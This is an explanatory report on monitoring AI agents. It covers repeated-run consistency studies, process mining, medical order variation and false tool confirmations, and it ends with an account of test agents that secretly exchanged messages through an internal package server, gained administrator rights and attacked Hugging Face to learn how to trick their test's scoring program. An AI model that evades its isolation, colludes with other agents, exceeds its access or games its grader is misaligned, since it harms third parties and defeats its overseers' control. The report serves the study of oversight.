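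*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested a method of this kind on six collections of agent trajectories. A simple classifier that read internal states scored 80.7 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best openly available safety model. More refined versions reached 86.2, but only 65.7 on a collection outside their training data. The method also requires access to a model's internal computation, which customers of a hosted model do not have, so the supplier would have to provide any such record.

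## Repeated runs of the same task

OpenAI's monitor evaluates what an agent did in one run, but a single run can't show what the agent would do on another attempt. If the refund agent pays the correct 240 dollars once, the shop still doesn't know how often it would pay 480. To find out, someone has to run the same task many times and analyze the runs as a set. Two studies from 2026 did this to test whether an agent whose runs differ is also more likely to be wrong.

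### The two experiments

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Each model attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The agent could search a small set of passages, open one, or submit an answer. On average, ten runs of one question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model.

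The same study ran the models five times on each of 50 programming tasks, where they could use any command. The number of steps per run varied more on these tasks than on the questions, with a standard deviation of 18 to 69 percent of the mean, compared with 8 to 22 percent. However, Mehta has success rates for only ten of the programming tasks, so the evidence about errors comes from the questions.

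In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and sending an email, booking a meeting or valuing an inventory, producing 1,140 traces. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the model. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, but often gave them different arguments. Their closing messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

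Both studies used older models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so their exact rates may not apply to current agents.

### Tool-sequence similarity and argument consistency

Yagubyan measures the choice of tools and the choice of arguments separately. Tool-sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names from two runs. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides it by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. For a set of ten runs, the score is the average over all 45 pairs.

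Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in two runs. Each argument name and its value together count as one item. The score for a position is the number of items the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. The final score averages these position scores over all positions that both runs reach, and over all pairs of runs.

The two refund runs, with invented tool names and arguments, show how this works:

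```
Run A   get_order(order=7731)
        read_policy(topic=refunds)
        issue_refund(order=7731, amount=240)

Run B   get_order(order=7731)
        read_memory(note=refund-policy)
        issue_refund(order=7731, amount=480)
```

One substitution turns the first list of tools into the second, so the tool-sequence similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The arguments of the first calls match completely, so they score 1. The second calls have no arguments in common, so they score 0. The third calls have the same order number but different amounts, so they share one of three distinct items and score 0.33. The average argument similarity is 0.44.

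Two more invented runs show a weakness of both measures:

| Run compared with run A | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|
| B reads the old note and pays $480 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| C reads the policy, makes an arithmetic mistake and pays $480 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| D looks up the policy under "returns" and pays $240 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Run C refunds twice the correct amount, but its tool-sequence similarity is perfect. Its argument consistency is higher than run D's, though run D only used a different search word. Both measures weight all differences equally, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

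Across all models and tasks, Yagubyan found an average tool-sequence similarity of 0.87 and an average argument consistency of 0.69. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered both. Argument consistency was 0.52 on these and 0.72 on the other tasks. Some of that variation is harmless, because a vague request has several reasonable answers.

### Does divergence predict error?

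Yagubyan finds that the consistency of tool sequences across runs is related to correctness. When the tool sequences in a model's ten runs of a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2 percent of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent below that level. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

The scoring method accounts for part of this result. A run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool, so when some runs skipped a tool, both the similarity and the number of correct runs fell. The checks on arguments were looser. One email passed if it had the right recipient and mentioned 3pm, whatever else it said, so differences in wording could hardly affect the result. The result therefore supports ignoring differences in how an email is phrased, but not differences in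 the amount of a payment.

Mehta tested a different measure, the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven of ten runs agree, the score is 0.7. Mehta measured how well this score predicts failure using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case has a lower agreement score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three questions with right answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two with wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.5. The wrong case has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong case, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

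Agreement on answers had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, depending on the model. Agreement on the action at step 2 had 0.49 to 0.60, which is close to chance. An operator could use agreement on answers by running a question three times and accepting the answer only if all three runs give the same one:

| Model | Correct in a single run | Questions on which three runs agree | Correct when three runs agree |
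|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% |

For the first three models, this removes a third to a half of the errors among accepted answers, but the operator must handle roughly four in ten questions or more another way. It has almost no benefit for Gemini 3 Pro. The study's conclusion gives the method's accuracy as 87 to 88 percent, but that range does not include Gemini.

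The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Yagubyan compared whole tool sequences, while Mehta's near-chance result concerns a single early step. Mehta also found that questions with more distinct sequences tended to have more errors, partly because agents vary their steps more and fail more often on hard questions. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the relation remained strong for Gemini 3 Pro, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. The adjustment may overcorrect, because it estimates difficulty from the same runs. Yagubyan reports no such adjustment for the link between similarity and correctness.

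Agreement on answers is easy to measure when the answer is a name or a date. Most agents that carry out tasks don't produce a short answer, and their closing messages almost never match. The closest equivalent is the result of the task, such as the amount refunded or the time of a meeting. In the refund example, comparing the amounts would separate runs A and D from runs B and C, which neither of the two measures does.

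### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

An agent can be wrong in the same way every time, as the refund agent would be if it always read the outdated note. Mehta calls a task consistent if its ten runs used at most two distinct sequences, and inconsistent if they used at least four. Between 5.5 and 10 percent of tasks, depending on the model, were consistent but had a wrong majority answer. The study's breakdown of tasks gives these shares:

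| Model | Consistent tasks answered correctly | Inconsistent tasks answered correctly | Wrongly answered tasks that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 73% | 28% |

The table leaves out tasks with exactly three sequences. The last column matters most to a monitor. Every model was right more often on consistent tasks, but a monitor that flagged only inconsistent tasks would have missed about two thirds of the tasks Claude got wrong, because Claude varied little between runs.

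The problem was worst on the 36 hardest questions. Across the four models, there were 61 cases of consistent behaviour on these questions, and the majority answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. One person, checking alone, judged about 30 percent of those 52 to be scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors in the 61 cases.

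Taking a majority vote among the runs helps little. With ten runs per question, voting raised Llama's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and Claude's by 2.0, and slightly lowered Gemini's. Mehta explains that a wrong action early in a run, such as a search for the wrong person, can commit the agent to a wrong path, and a vote cannot correct an error that most runs share.

An operator can also raise agreement without improving the agent. In a smaller test on 20 questions, Gemini 3 Pro produced an average of 2.2 distinct sequences in five runs at a temperature of 0.7 and only one at temperature 0, but its accuracy was 75 percent at both settings. At first, Gemini had produced identical sequences in over 99 percent of runs at 0.7 too, because the supplier's service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. Agreement scores are therefore comparable only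 between runs with the same settings, and only if the service applies them.

### Is it enough to check the first two calls?

Yagubyan proposes a lightweight method for use in production. The operator runs a type of task several times to establish a reference sequence of tool calls, then compares only the first two calls of each new run with that sequence. According to the paper, this comparison captures 60 percent of behavioural variance.

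Sixty percent of first divergences, the points where two runs first differ, fell within the first two steps. This figure excludes later differences between the same runs, so it isn't a share of all variation. The runs were also short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for easy tasks and 3.0 for hard ones, so two calls were often most of the run. The average first divergence came at step 2.2.

In short runs, most first divergences can fall within the first two calls even if early steps are no more variable than later ones. Suppose two runs that have matched so far have a 20 percent chance of differing at each call. If the runs have three calls, 74 percent of first divergences will fall within the first two, and if they have four, 61 percent will. The reported figure is therefore no evidence that variation is concentrated at the start, and it gives no reason to expect that checking the first two calls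 would be enough in a run of a hundred.

The figure also varies between models. In Mehta's study, the runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5 percent of questions for Llama, but on only 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5. The check would have missed most differences for those two models. The study also reports that only 74 percent of pairs of Claude runs matched at step 2. The two results can't use the same definition of a match, so an operator would have to settle that definition before using either.

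A difference between runs doesn't necessarily indicate an error. A February version of Mehta's paper described early divergence as a promising warning of errors, but in the later analysis, agreement at step 2 barely predicted them. Yagubyan writes that a run that departs from the reference is nearly three times as likely to fail, but the published comparison is between sets of ten runs with high and low similarity. It doesn't test whether the run that differs from the rest of its set is the one that fails.

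With run A as the reference, the check would flag run B at its second call, when the agent reads the memory note. It would also flag a run in which the agent read an up-to-date note, and it would pass run C, in which the agent makes its mistake in the third call. The check is a useful filter if a person can review the flagged runs with little effort, but passing it is a weak reason to trust a run.

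### How many runs are enough

Mehta gives a limit on how far the agreement score from k runs may be from its true value:

```
error ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )
```

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true error is larger, which is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. With ten runs, the error is √(ln(40)/20), or about 0.43. If nine of the ten runs agree, the true share could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1. To reduce the error to 0.1, an operator needs about 185 runs of the task.

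The proof applies to an answer fixed before the runs begin, but the agreement score uses whichever answer is most common in those runs, which biases the score upwards. Suppose an agent is equally likely to give either of two answers. Each answer has a true share of 0.5, but the most common answer in ten runs will have an average share of 0.62. Three runs of this agent will all agree a quarter of the time. An operator can avoid the bias by choosing the answer from one batch of runs and measuring its share in a second batch.

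The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If each run saves a note that the next one reads, ten such runs provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

A less cautious formula, based on the normal approximation, appears in a study by three IBM researchers. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, use it to estimate how often an agent takes a particular branch, and add a second formula for rare branches. These are the numbers of runs needed for one task at 95 percent confidence:

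| What the operator wants to establish | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The share of runs with a given answer, within 0.1 | 185 by Mehta's bound; at most 97 by the normal approximation |
| The same share, within 0.05 | 738 by Mehta's bound; at most 385 by the normal approximation |
| At least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs | 299 |
| That a failure occurs in less than 0.1% of runs, if none has occurred so far | About 3,000 |

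The third row also shows that after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. For a shop that processes 1,000 refunds a day, that would mean about ten wrong refunds daily.

Both studies get fairly precise averages from ten runs per task because they combine many tasks, but the score for any one task remains rough. When Yagubyan split each task's runs in half, the similarity scores from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.66.

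An agent's average score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks change. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran web agents three times on 187 shopping tasks. The basic agent, using GPT-5.4-mini, completed an average of 38.5 percent of the tasks, with a standard deviation of under one point between runs. But it completed 87 tasks at least once and only 52 every time, so the outcome changed on 35. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use a chemistry simulator, the totals had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, while 59 percent of the questions switched between right and wrong.

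Single runs can also put models in the wrong order. Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question for each of the four models and ranked the models by accuracy. In 29.3 percent of these draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs.

### Why production rarely supplies repeated runs

Customers rarely send the same task twice, and even if they did, the first run would change the conditions for the second. Once the shop has refunded order 7731, the agent would find the order already refunded on a second run. If it paid the refund again, the test would cost the shop money.

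The agent also changes. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, another IBM paper, recommend measuring how behaviour is distributed across runs and how far it departs from reference runs, or "golden traces". But they note that each agent becomes unique as it accumulates knowledge, and that its tools may change or disappear while it runs. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) counts the model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment as parts of the system under assessment, because a change to any of them may change the runs. If the shop ran 300 tests in March and switched models in April, those tests would no longer establish the agent's failure rate.

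The shop could collect small sets of repeated runs in production by letting the agent do everything except pay. Three copies of the agent could each look up the order and propose a refund, and the shop would pay only if all three sums matched. If the agent gets 2 percent of refunds wrong, independently in each run and always by proposing the full price, the sums would differ for 5.9 percent of refunds. At 1,000 refunds a day, a person would have to check about 59. All three copies would propose the same wrong sum less than once in 100,000 refunds.

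Running three copies of the agent would roughly triple the cost of the model calls, and the check relies on their errors being independent. If an outdated note causes the overpayment, all three copies might read it and agree on 480 dollars.

### Simulated tools and other substitutes

With simulated tools, an agent can issue the same refund 300 times without moving any money. Simulation is the most practical way to obtain many runs, and it lets a tester start each one from the same state. But the tools in Yagubyan's study always gave the same reply to the same call, and Yagubyan acknowledges that real tools may make agents less consistent. Hajimiri and colleagues list slow pages, timeouts and temporary server errors as sources of variation between runs of web agents. A simulator can include such faults, but only those its builders thought of. A simulated shop with an empty memory would also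 not reveal the overpayment, because the outdated note exists only in the real agent's memory.

A monitor can also repeat one decision instead of the whole run. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) queries an agent several times at its current point in a task and compares its intended actions and the changes it expects from them. The shop could ask for ten proposed refunds before paying one. Unlike a simulator, this method can measure variation in the next step of a live task. But every query uses the same record of the run so far, so if the agent has already read the old note, all ten proposals may be for 480 dollars.

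*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) takes stored trajectories and calculates how probable each recorded action would have been for a given agent, without running the agent. An operator could use this to check whether a new model would probably make the same choices as the old one. The method needs access to the model's probabilities. According to the paper, the stored trajectories are also limited in number and may not resemble the situations the new agent would get itself into.

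### Mapping many runs with process mining

Process mining uses records of events to reconstruct how work is actually done. It was developed for business processes such as handling insurance claims. Each record needs a time, the name of an activity and an identifier for the case it belongs to. The software combines many cases into one map that shows which activities follow which, and how often.

Fournier and colleagues applied it to a small calculator they built from three agents: a manager, one that splits up expressions, and one that does the arithmetic with tools. They ran the calculator 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 * 4/5. Each row of the combined log recorded one tool call by one agent, and each run was a case. One map showed the order and frequency of the calls. Another showed which calls appeared to depend on others, and where the runs split into different branches.

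The maps showed two kinds of unplanned behaviour. In a few runs, the arithmetic agent used a tool for evaluating parentheses although the input had no parentheses, because the model had added them. In most runs, the manager did arithmetic itself, although its instructions told it only to delegate. The researchers gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still made some tool calls. After they also made the instructions stricter, only the arithmetic agent used the tools.

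The researchers tried to separate planned from unplanned variation by describing one split to a language model and asking it to find the instruction that caused the split. In some runs the arithmetic agent did the addition that followed a division, and in others the manager did it. The model pointed to an instruction about the order of operations. That instruction explains why addition came next, but not why the agent doing it changed, so a developer still had to notice the problem.

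Even 290 runs were few for this purpose, because only 122 of them reached the split. That gave a margin of error of 5.66 percentage points for the share that took each branch. To be 95 percent sure of seeing a branch that occurs in 1 percent of cases, the researchers would have needed 176 more runs through the split, or about 418 more runs overall. They decided a toy example did not justify the extra runs.

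A simple rule against tool calls by the manager would have flagged the first run that broke it. But with the map, nobody had to think of the rule first, and the map also showed that the behaviour was usual. The study doesn't test whether runs on unusual branches gave wrong results more often. It also doesn't show that an operator can pool runs of different tasks, because all 290 runs had the same input. Fournier and colleagues leave multiple inputs and real applications to future work.

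### Pooling runs of similar tasks

Pooling would give a shop thousands of refunds to compare, even though each order occurs only once. But the shop first has to give equivalent steps the same name. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model read all the conversations and write a shared list of activities, such as "request confirmation". The model then labels each turn, so that different phrasings of the same request become one point on the map. A labeling mistake can hide a real difference on the map or create a false one.

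The shop also has to compare a value that should be the same across orders, such as the refund as a share of the price. Refund amounts vary by customer, but this share should be 50 percent for all ordinary returns after 30 days. If 98 percent of these refunds are for half the price and 2 percent are for the full price, the 2 percent are worth checking. Some may be correct, for instance if the shop refunds faulty goods in full, because differences within a pool of orders can come from the orders themselves. When the same order is rerun, any difference comes from the agent or its surroundings.

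*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) uses entropy to express the spread of actions in a set of runs as a single number. Entropy is zero if every run takes the same action and one bit if two actions are equally common. For the 98 and 2 percent split it is 0.14 bits, and it would rise to 0.24 if the rare action doubled to 4 percent. Such a rise could alert an operator to a change in behaviour that nobody had defined beforehand. Once the shop knows which action to watch, a plain count is easier to interpret. The study tested its measures only on artificial traces with known patterns and on one agent built in two frameworks, so it is not yet clear how well they detect faults in production.

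Summaries of a pool of runs can also leave out the runs that a monitor most needs. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), software grouped the final answers of an access-control agent. Two groups held 58 and 37 answers, and three other answers each formed a separate group. The analysis treated these three as negligible. That is reasonable for improving typical behaviour, but one of the three might be the decision that lets an intruder in.

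At large scale, cost becomes a reason to pool steps automatically. *Taxi* (2026) groups similar steps from many runs into a tree of clusters, so that an analyst can find, for example, the same unnecessary step in thousands of runs. It describes the alternative, having a language model read every trajectory, as prohibitively expensive at production volumes. Zhang and colleagues paid six cents per full trace. At that price, a service with a million runs a day would spend about 60,000 dollars daily. Reading the shop's 1,000 refunds would cost 60 dollars at most, and probably much less because their traces are short. The shop could afford to have a model check every refund against the current policy, which would also catch an overpayment common to all the runs.

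## Hospital orders that change between runs

Yagubyan's consistency measures weight every difference between two tool calls equally, so a changed search word counts as much as a changed payment. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, looked for the differences that matter in the orders a medical agent files in a patient's record. They ran agents five times on each simulated clinical task, with identical inputs, and compared the orders as well as the pass or fail verdicts.

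### The tasks and the models

The tasks come from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent works with a simulated hospital's record server. The agent reads records with GET requests and files an order with a POST request, which sends the details to a particular web address. It has at most eight turns. The researchers used the five families of tasks that can involve an order. In one, the agent records an observation, such as a blood pressure, which the researchers also count as an order. In another, it requests a referral. The other three depend on the patient's laboratory results. In one of these, the agent should order magnesium only if the patient's last magnesium level is recent and low, so filing nothing is sometimes correct.

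Two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each attempted ten tasks from each family, five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs on 50 tasks. A hospital could run either model on its own computers without sending patient data to a supplier. Both models were compressed to store each internal number in about four bits.

### What temperature does

Temperature, the setting for how random the choice of each token is, acts on the scores, z, that the model gives to every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities with this formula, where T is the temperature:

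```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a toy example in which a customer-service agent chooses among four actions, each treated as a single token. The probabilities at temperatures 1 and 2 are theirs, and the same formula gives those at the hospital study's settings:

| Action | Score | T = 0.05 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
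| Look up the order | 2.5 | Almost 100% | 75.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 1 in 10 billion | 14.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | Smaller still | 8.9% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | Smaller still | 0.5% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

In the hospital study's runs at a temperature of 0.7, tokens were also sampled only from the most likely ones whose probabilities together reached 90 percent. In the toy example, this would leave the first two actions.

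At a temperature of 0.05, a model nearly always selects the top-scoring token, except when two scores are almost tied. If the top two scores differ by 0.05, the model still has a 27 percent chance of selecting the lower one. An agent's behavior can therefore vary between runs even at this setting.

### How the orders differed

Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the five runs of each task at three layers: the orders filed, the path the agent took, and the benchmark's verdict. They calculated the order measures only for tasks where at least one run filed an order. For Llama at 0.7, there were 43 such tasks:

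| Measure | When a task counts as varying | Tasks, out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Different orders | The requests differ in any detail or in their address, or some runs file nothing | 43 |
| Omitted orders | Some runs file an order and others file none | 26 |
| Different destinations | Runs that filed orders sent them to different addresses | 12 |
| Different clinical content | Runs that filed orders gave a different code, value, medicine or dose | 28 |

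The first measure includes all the others, so 43 out of 43 is not a separate finding. It also counts a task if even one run differs, so more reruns can raise it but never lower it. The researchers therefore report the share of pairs of runs whose orders differed, which was 78 percent for Llama at 0.7.

Of the 28 tasks whose clinical content differed between runs, 23 differed in the code that identifies the procedure or the substance or quantity measured. Recorded values differed in 18, medicines in 5 and doses in 3, and some tasks differed in more than one way. In one task, three runs recorded the same blood pressure, 118/77, in three ways. One filed "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. The other two used the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, but one filed 118 and the other 77. A diastolic pressure of 118 would suggest severe high blood pressure in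 a patient whose reading was normal.

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the transcript marks a missing order. In the 26 tasks with omissions, 72 runs filed no order. The agent declared itself finished in 61 of these runs, ended on a malformed action in seven, and ran out of turns in four. In tasks that depend on laboratory results, placing the order may have been the mistake, rather than omitting it, and the study does not separate the two cases. But the correct decision was the same for all five runs of a task, so at least one run must have been wrong.

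### When two orders count as the same

Two requests can differ in their text and still ask for the same thing. Comparing raw text therefore exaggerates how much an agent varies, while comparing verdicts can hide a changed order. The study's data show how many tasks count as varying under different rules:

| What has to differ | Llama at 0.7, out of 43 | Llama at 0.05, out of 21 | Qwen at 0.7, out of 20 | Qwen at 0.05, out of 20 |
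|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the path taken | 43 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Anything in the orders, including their absence | 43 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Codes, values, medicines, doses or labels | 33 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Codes, values, medicines or doses | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The verdict | 21 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

For Llama at 0.05, the answer ranges from none of the tasks to more than half. Labels account for much of this range. Two runs may file the same procedure code with different labels, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral". Bellibatlu and colleagues ignore labels when they compare clinical content, because the code identifies the procedure. This is reasonable when a computer reads the codes, but a label that named a different operation could mislead a doctor.

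Dates and status fields did not change the count. They varied in 11 of the 43 tasks for Llama at 0.7, but always alongside another difference. That may not hold in a real hospital, because MedAgentBench gives the agent a fixed clock. With a live clock, orders from two runs would normally have different times, and a rule that compared times would count nearly every task as varying.

Some agents sent a referral to the server's general address instead of the one for service requests. Some servers can route such a request correctly based on its contents, so the researchers tested the benchmark's own record server by sending an identical referral to both addresses. The server stored the order sent to the service-request address and returned "201 Created". It returned "400 Bad Request" for the referral sent to the general address, so no order was created.

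*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) proposes treating two actions as the same if they have the same goal, main output, preconditions and change of state, regardless of the address. This helps when comparing agents that use different software, because the same referral may need a different address in each system. But applying the rule here would require knowing that only one of the two requests created an order, and MedAgentBench's transcript records both as successful.

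A language model can also judge whether two calls are equivalent. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1's labels matched manual labels on 29 of 30 pairs. It labeled 94 percent of the pairs with the same tool but different arguments as contradictory, so on that sample it was almost as strict as a text comparison. It also labeled 2.3 percent of 1,602 pairs with identical tools and arguments as contradictory. Ordinary code would have matched all the identical pairs correctly, so a monitor should use a model only for pairs that differ.

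### Failing in different ways with the same score

In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at 0.7, the benchmark failed all five runs even though their orders differed. The same happened in all ten tasks where Qwen's orders varied at 0.7. A developer can see from a score of zero out of five that the agent failed, but not whether an order was missing or had a wrong address or a wrong code. Each of these errors needs a different repair and would do different harm in a hospital.

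Bellibatlu and colleagues found no case in which the agent passed every run but changed what it ordered. Across both models and temperatures, there were 38 cases in which the orders differed but the verdict stayed the same. The agent failed every run in 36 of them, and in the other two the orders differed only in a label. The study therefore shows agents failing with different orders from run to run, and the researchers say they would need stronger models to show agents succeeding with different orders. At temperature 0.7, Llama passed only 18 percent of its runs and Qwen passed 30 percent.

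Stable orders were not necessarily better. On the ten tasks that involved recording observations, Llama at a temperature of 0.05 filed the same orders in all five runs of each task and failed every time. At 0.7, its orders varied in every task, but 28 percent of the runs passed.

The rates probably apply only to this set-up. Tasks within a family resemble one another, so the 43 tasks are weaker evidence than 43 unrelated ones would be. For example, the ten tasks on which Qwen's orders varied at temperature 0.7 were all referrals, while its orders never varied on the ten observation tasks. The agents also had to write their own web requests, which caused many of the faults. A newer version of MedAgentBench supplies ready-made tools, and GPT-4.1 has reached 91 percent success with it, although an agent that usually succeeds could still vary between runs.

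Llama also filed orders in more tasks at the higher temperature, 43 at 0.7 compared with 21 at 0.05, so many of the newly varying tasks were ones where it had filed nothing at the lower setting. In the 20 tasks where it filed orders at both settings, ten changed from stable to varying and none changed the other way. This is evidence that temperature affects the orders themselves, at least for this model.

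Compression might also have caused some of the variation, so the researchers repeated the Qwen runs at 0.7 with a less compressed version that uses eight bits per number. The same ten tasks varied again, but in different ways. The agent no longer sent orders to different addresses. It omitted the order in some runs of all ten tasks, up from four, and the clinical content differed in three.

### Confirmations of orders that nobody received

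MedAgentBench never sends an agent's orders to the record server. It checks only that each request is in a readable format, then tells the agent only that the order succeeded. Its developers disclose this in their paper and explain that the server takes about 90 seconds to start, so resetting it after every run would be slow. Agents in the study filed 189 service requests, and afterwards the server contained none.

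A log of these runs would be accurate about what the agent was told but wrong about what happened to the patient's file. Even an order sent to the wrong address gets a confirmation, so the agent has no reason to try again. Some agents might have corrected the address after a "400 Bad Request" error, so the pass rates may understate what these models can do. The grading did not accept wrong addresses, since no run that passed had sent an order to an address the server would refuse.

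Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark should at least return refusals, because a refused order leaves nothing to reset. *PhysicianBench* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each task its own record server in an isolated container, so agents can create orders without affecting other tasks.

False confirmations also occur outside benchmarks. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, studied commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. The software that runs an agent often closes the command's input, so nobody can answer. In 18 of 156 such cases, the command skipped the requested action but still returned status 0, which conventionally means success; `rm -i`, for example, left the files in place. In another 12 cases, the program went ahead without the confirmation it would normally request. The researchers chose commands that ask questions,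 so these figures are not an error rate for commands in general.

Their remedy keeps the input open and tells the agent when a program is waiting for an answer. In tests with five models, false claims of success fell from 34 to 9. The models were the same, so the improvement came from what the agents could observe.

A tool can also report failure after an action has succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes requests that time out after the server has already carried them out. If a refund request timed out this way, the agent might refund the customer twice. Checking the result immediately may not help, because some databases briefly return old data after a change. A tool can also return a success code for an action that was only partly completed. To find out whether a refund or a hospital order took effect, a monitor has to check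 the payment service or record server and allow time for it to update.

### Exact repetition at temperature zero

Steinder and Franke claim that identical inputs produce a different path on each run. Bellibatlu and colleagues found an exception on their own equipment. They sent three clinical prompts to both models at temperature 0, with and without a fixed random seed. For each of the 12 combinations of prompt, model and seed setting, 20 identical requests all produced the same text. This agrees with an earlier result in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) for a model on the researchers' own hardware.

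The test used single replies, but Hydari and Iqbal argue that its result extends to a whole run. If the model's first reply is the same, the agent makes the same tool call. If the tool then returns the same result, the next prompt is also the same, and this continues until the agent stops. MedAgentBench's tools do return the same results, because its records never change and its clock is fixed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore avoided temperature 0 in the main study, since five reruns would have produced the same run five times. The argument also applies at higher temperatures if each run starts from the same seed, because the random number generator then produces the same sequence.

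The texts repeated exactly when the server handled one request at a time. When the researchers added other requests, 4 of the 12 combinations produced two or three different texts in 20 attempts. In one of these, the texts recommended the same urgent action in different words. A prompt that asked only for a number from a patient's notes always got the same reply. The researchers did not repeat the full agent runs on a busy server, so the study does not show how often sharing a server would change an order.

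Suppliers could offer exact repetition on shared servers, but this has slowed processing considerably. *LLM-42* reports a test in which one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's output by 56 percent. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, describe a method that takes 4 to 17 percent longer per token than standard serving, while existing repeatable modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They tested it on two models, with settings tuned to the server's load.

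Steinder and Franke's claim is therefore too broad. A hospital that runs its own model at temperature 0, one request at a time, could reproduce a faulty order by rerunning the task if it first restored the patient's record to its earlier state. It would also need the same build of the model, since the four-bit and eight-bit versions of Qwen failed in different ways. A customer of a hosted model may have to rely on a recording of the original run.

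## The Hugging Face breach and groups of agents

Agents meant to run separately can still influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in a security test, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

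On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers what the agents did and why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. It did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

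### From the first message to attribution

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

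The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI. They discovered they could also write to this server and read what other agents had written there, so they used it as a message board. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
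| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message on the server, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity makes the server unavailable; OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator rights, rebuilds the server and resumes testing |
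| 8 July | Agents set up a new board on the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

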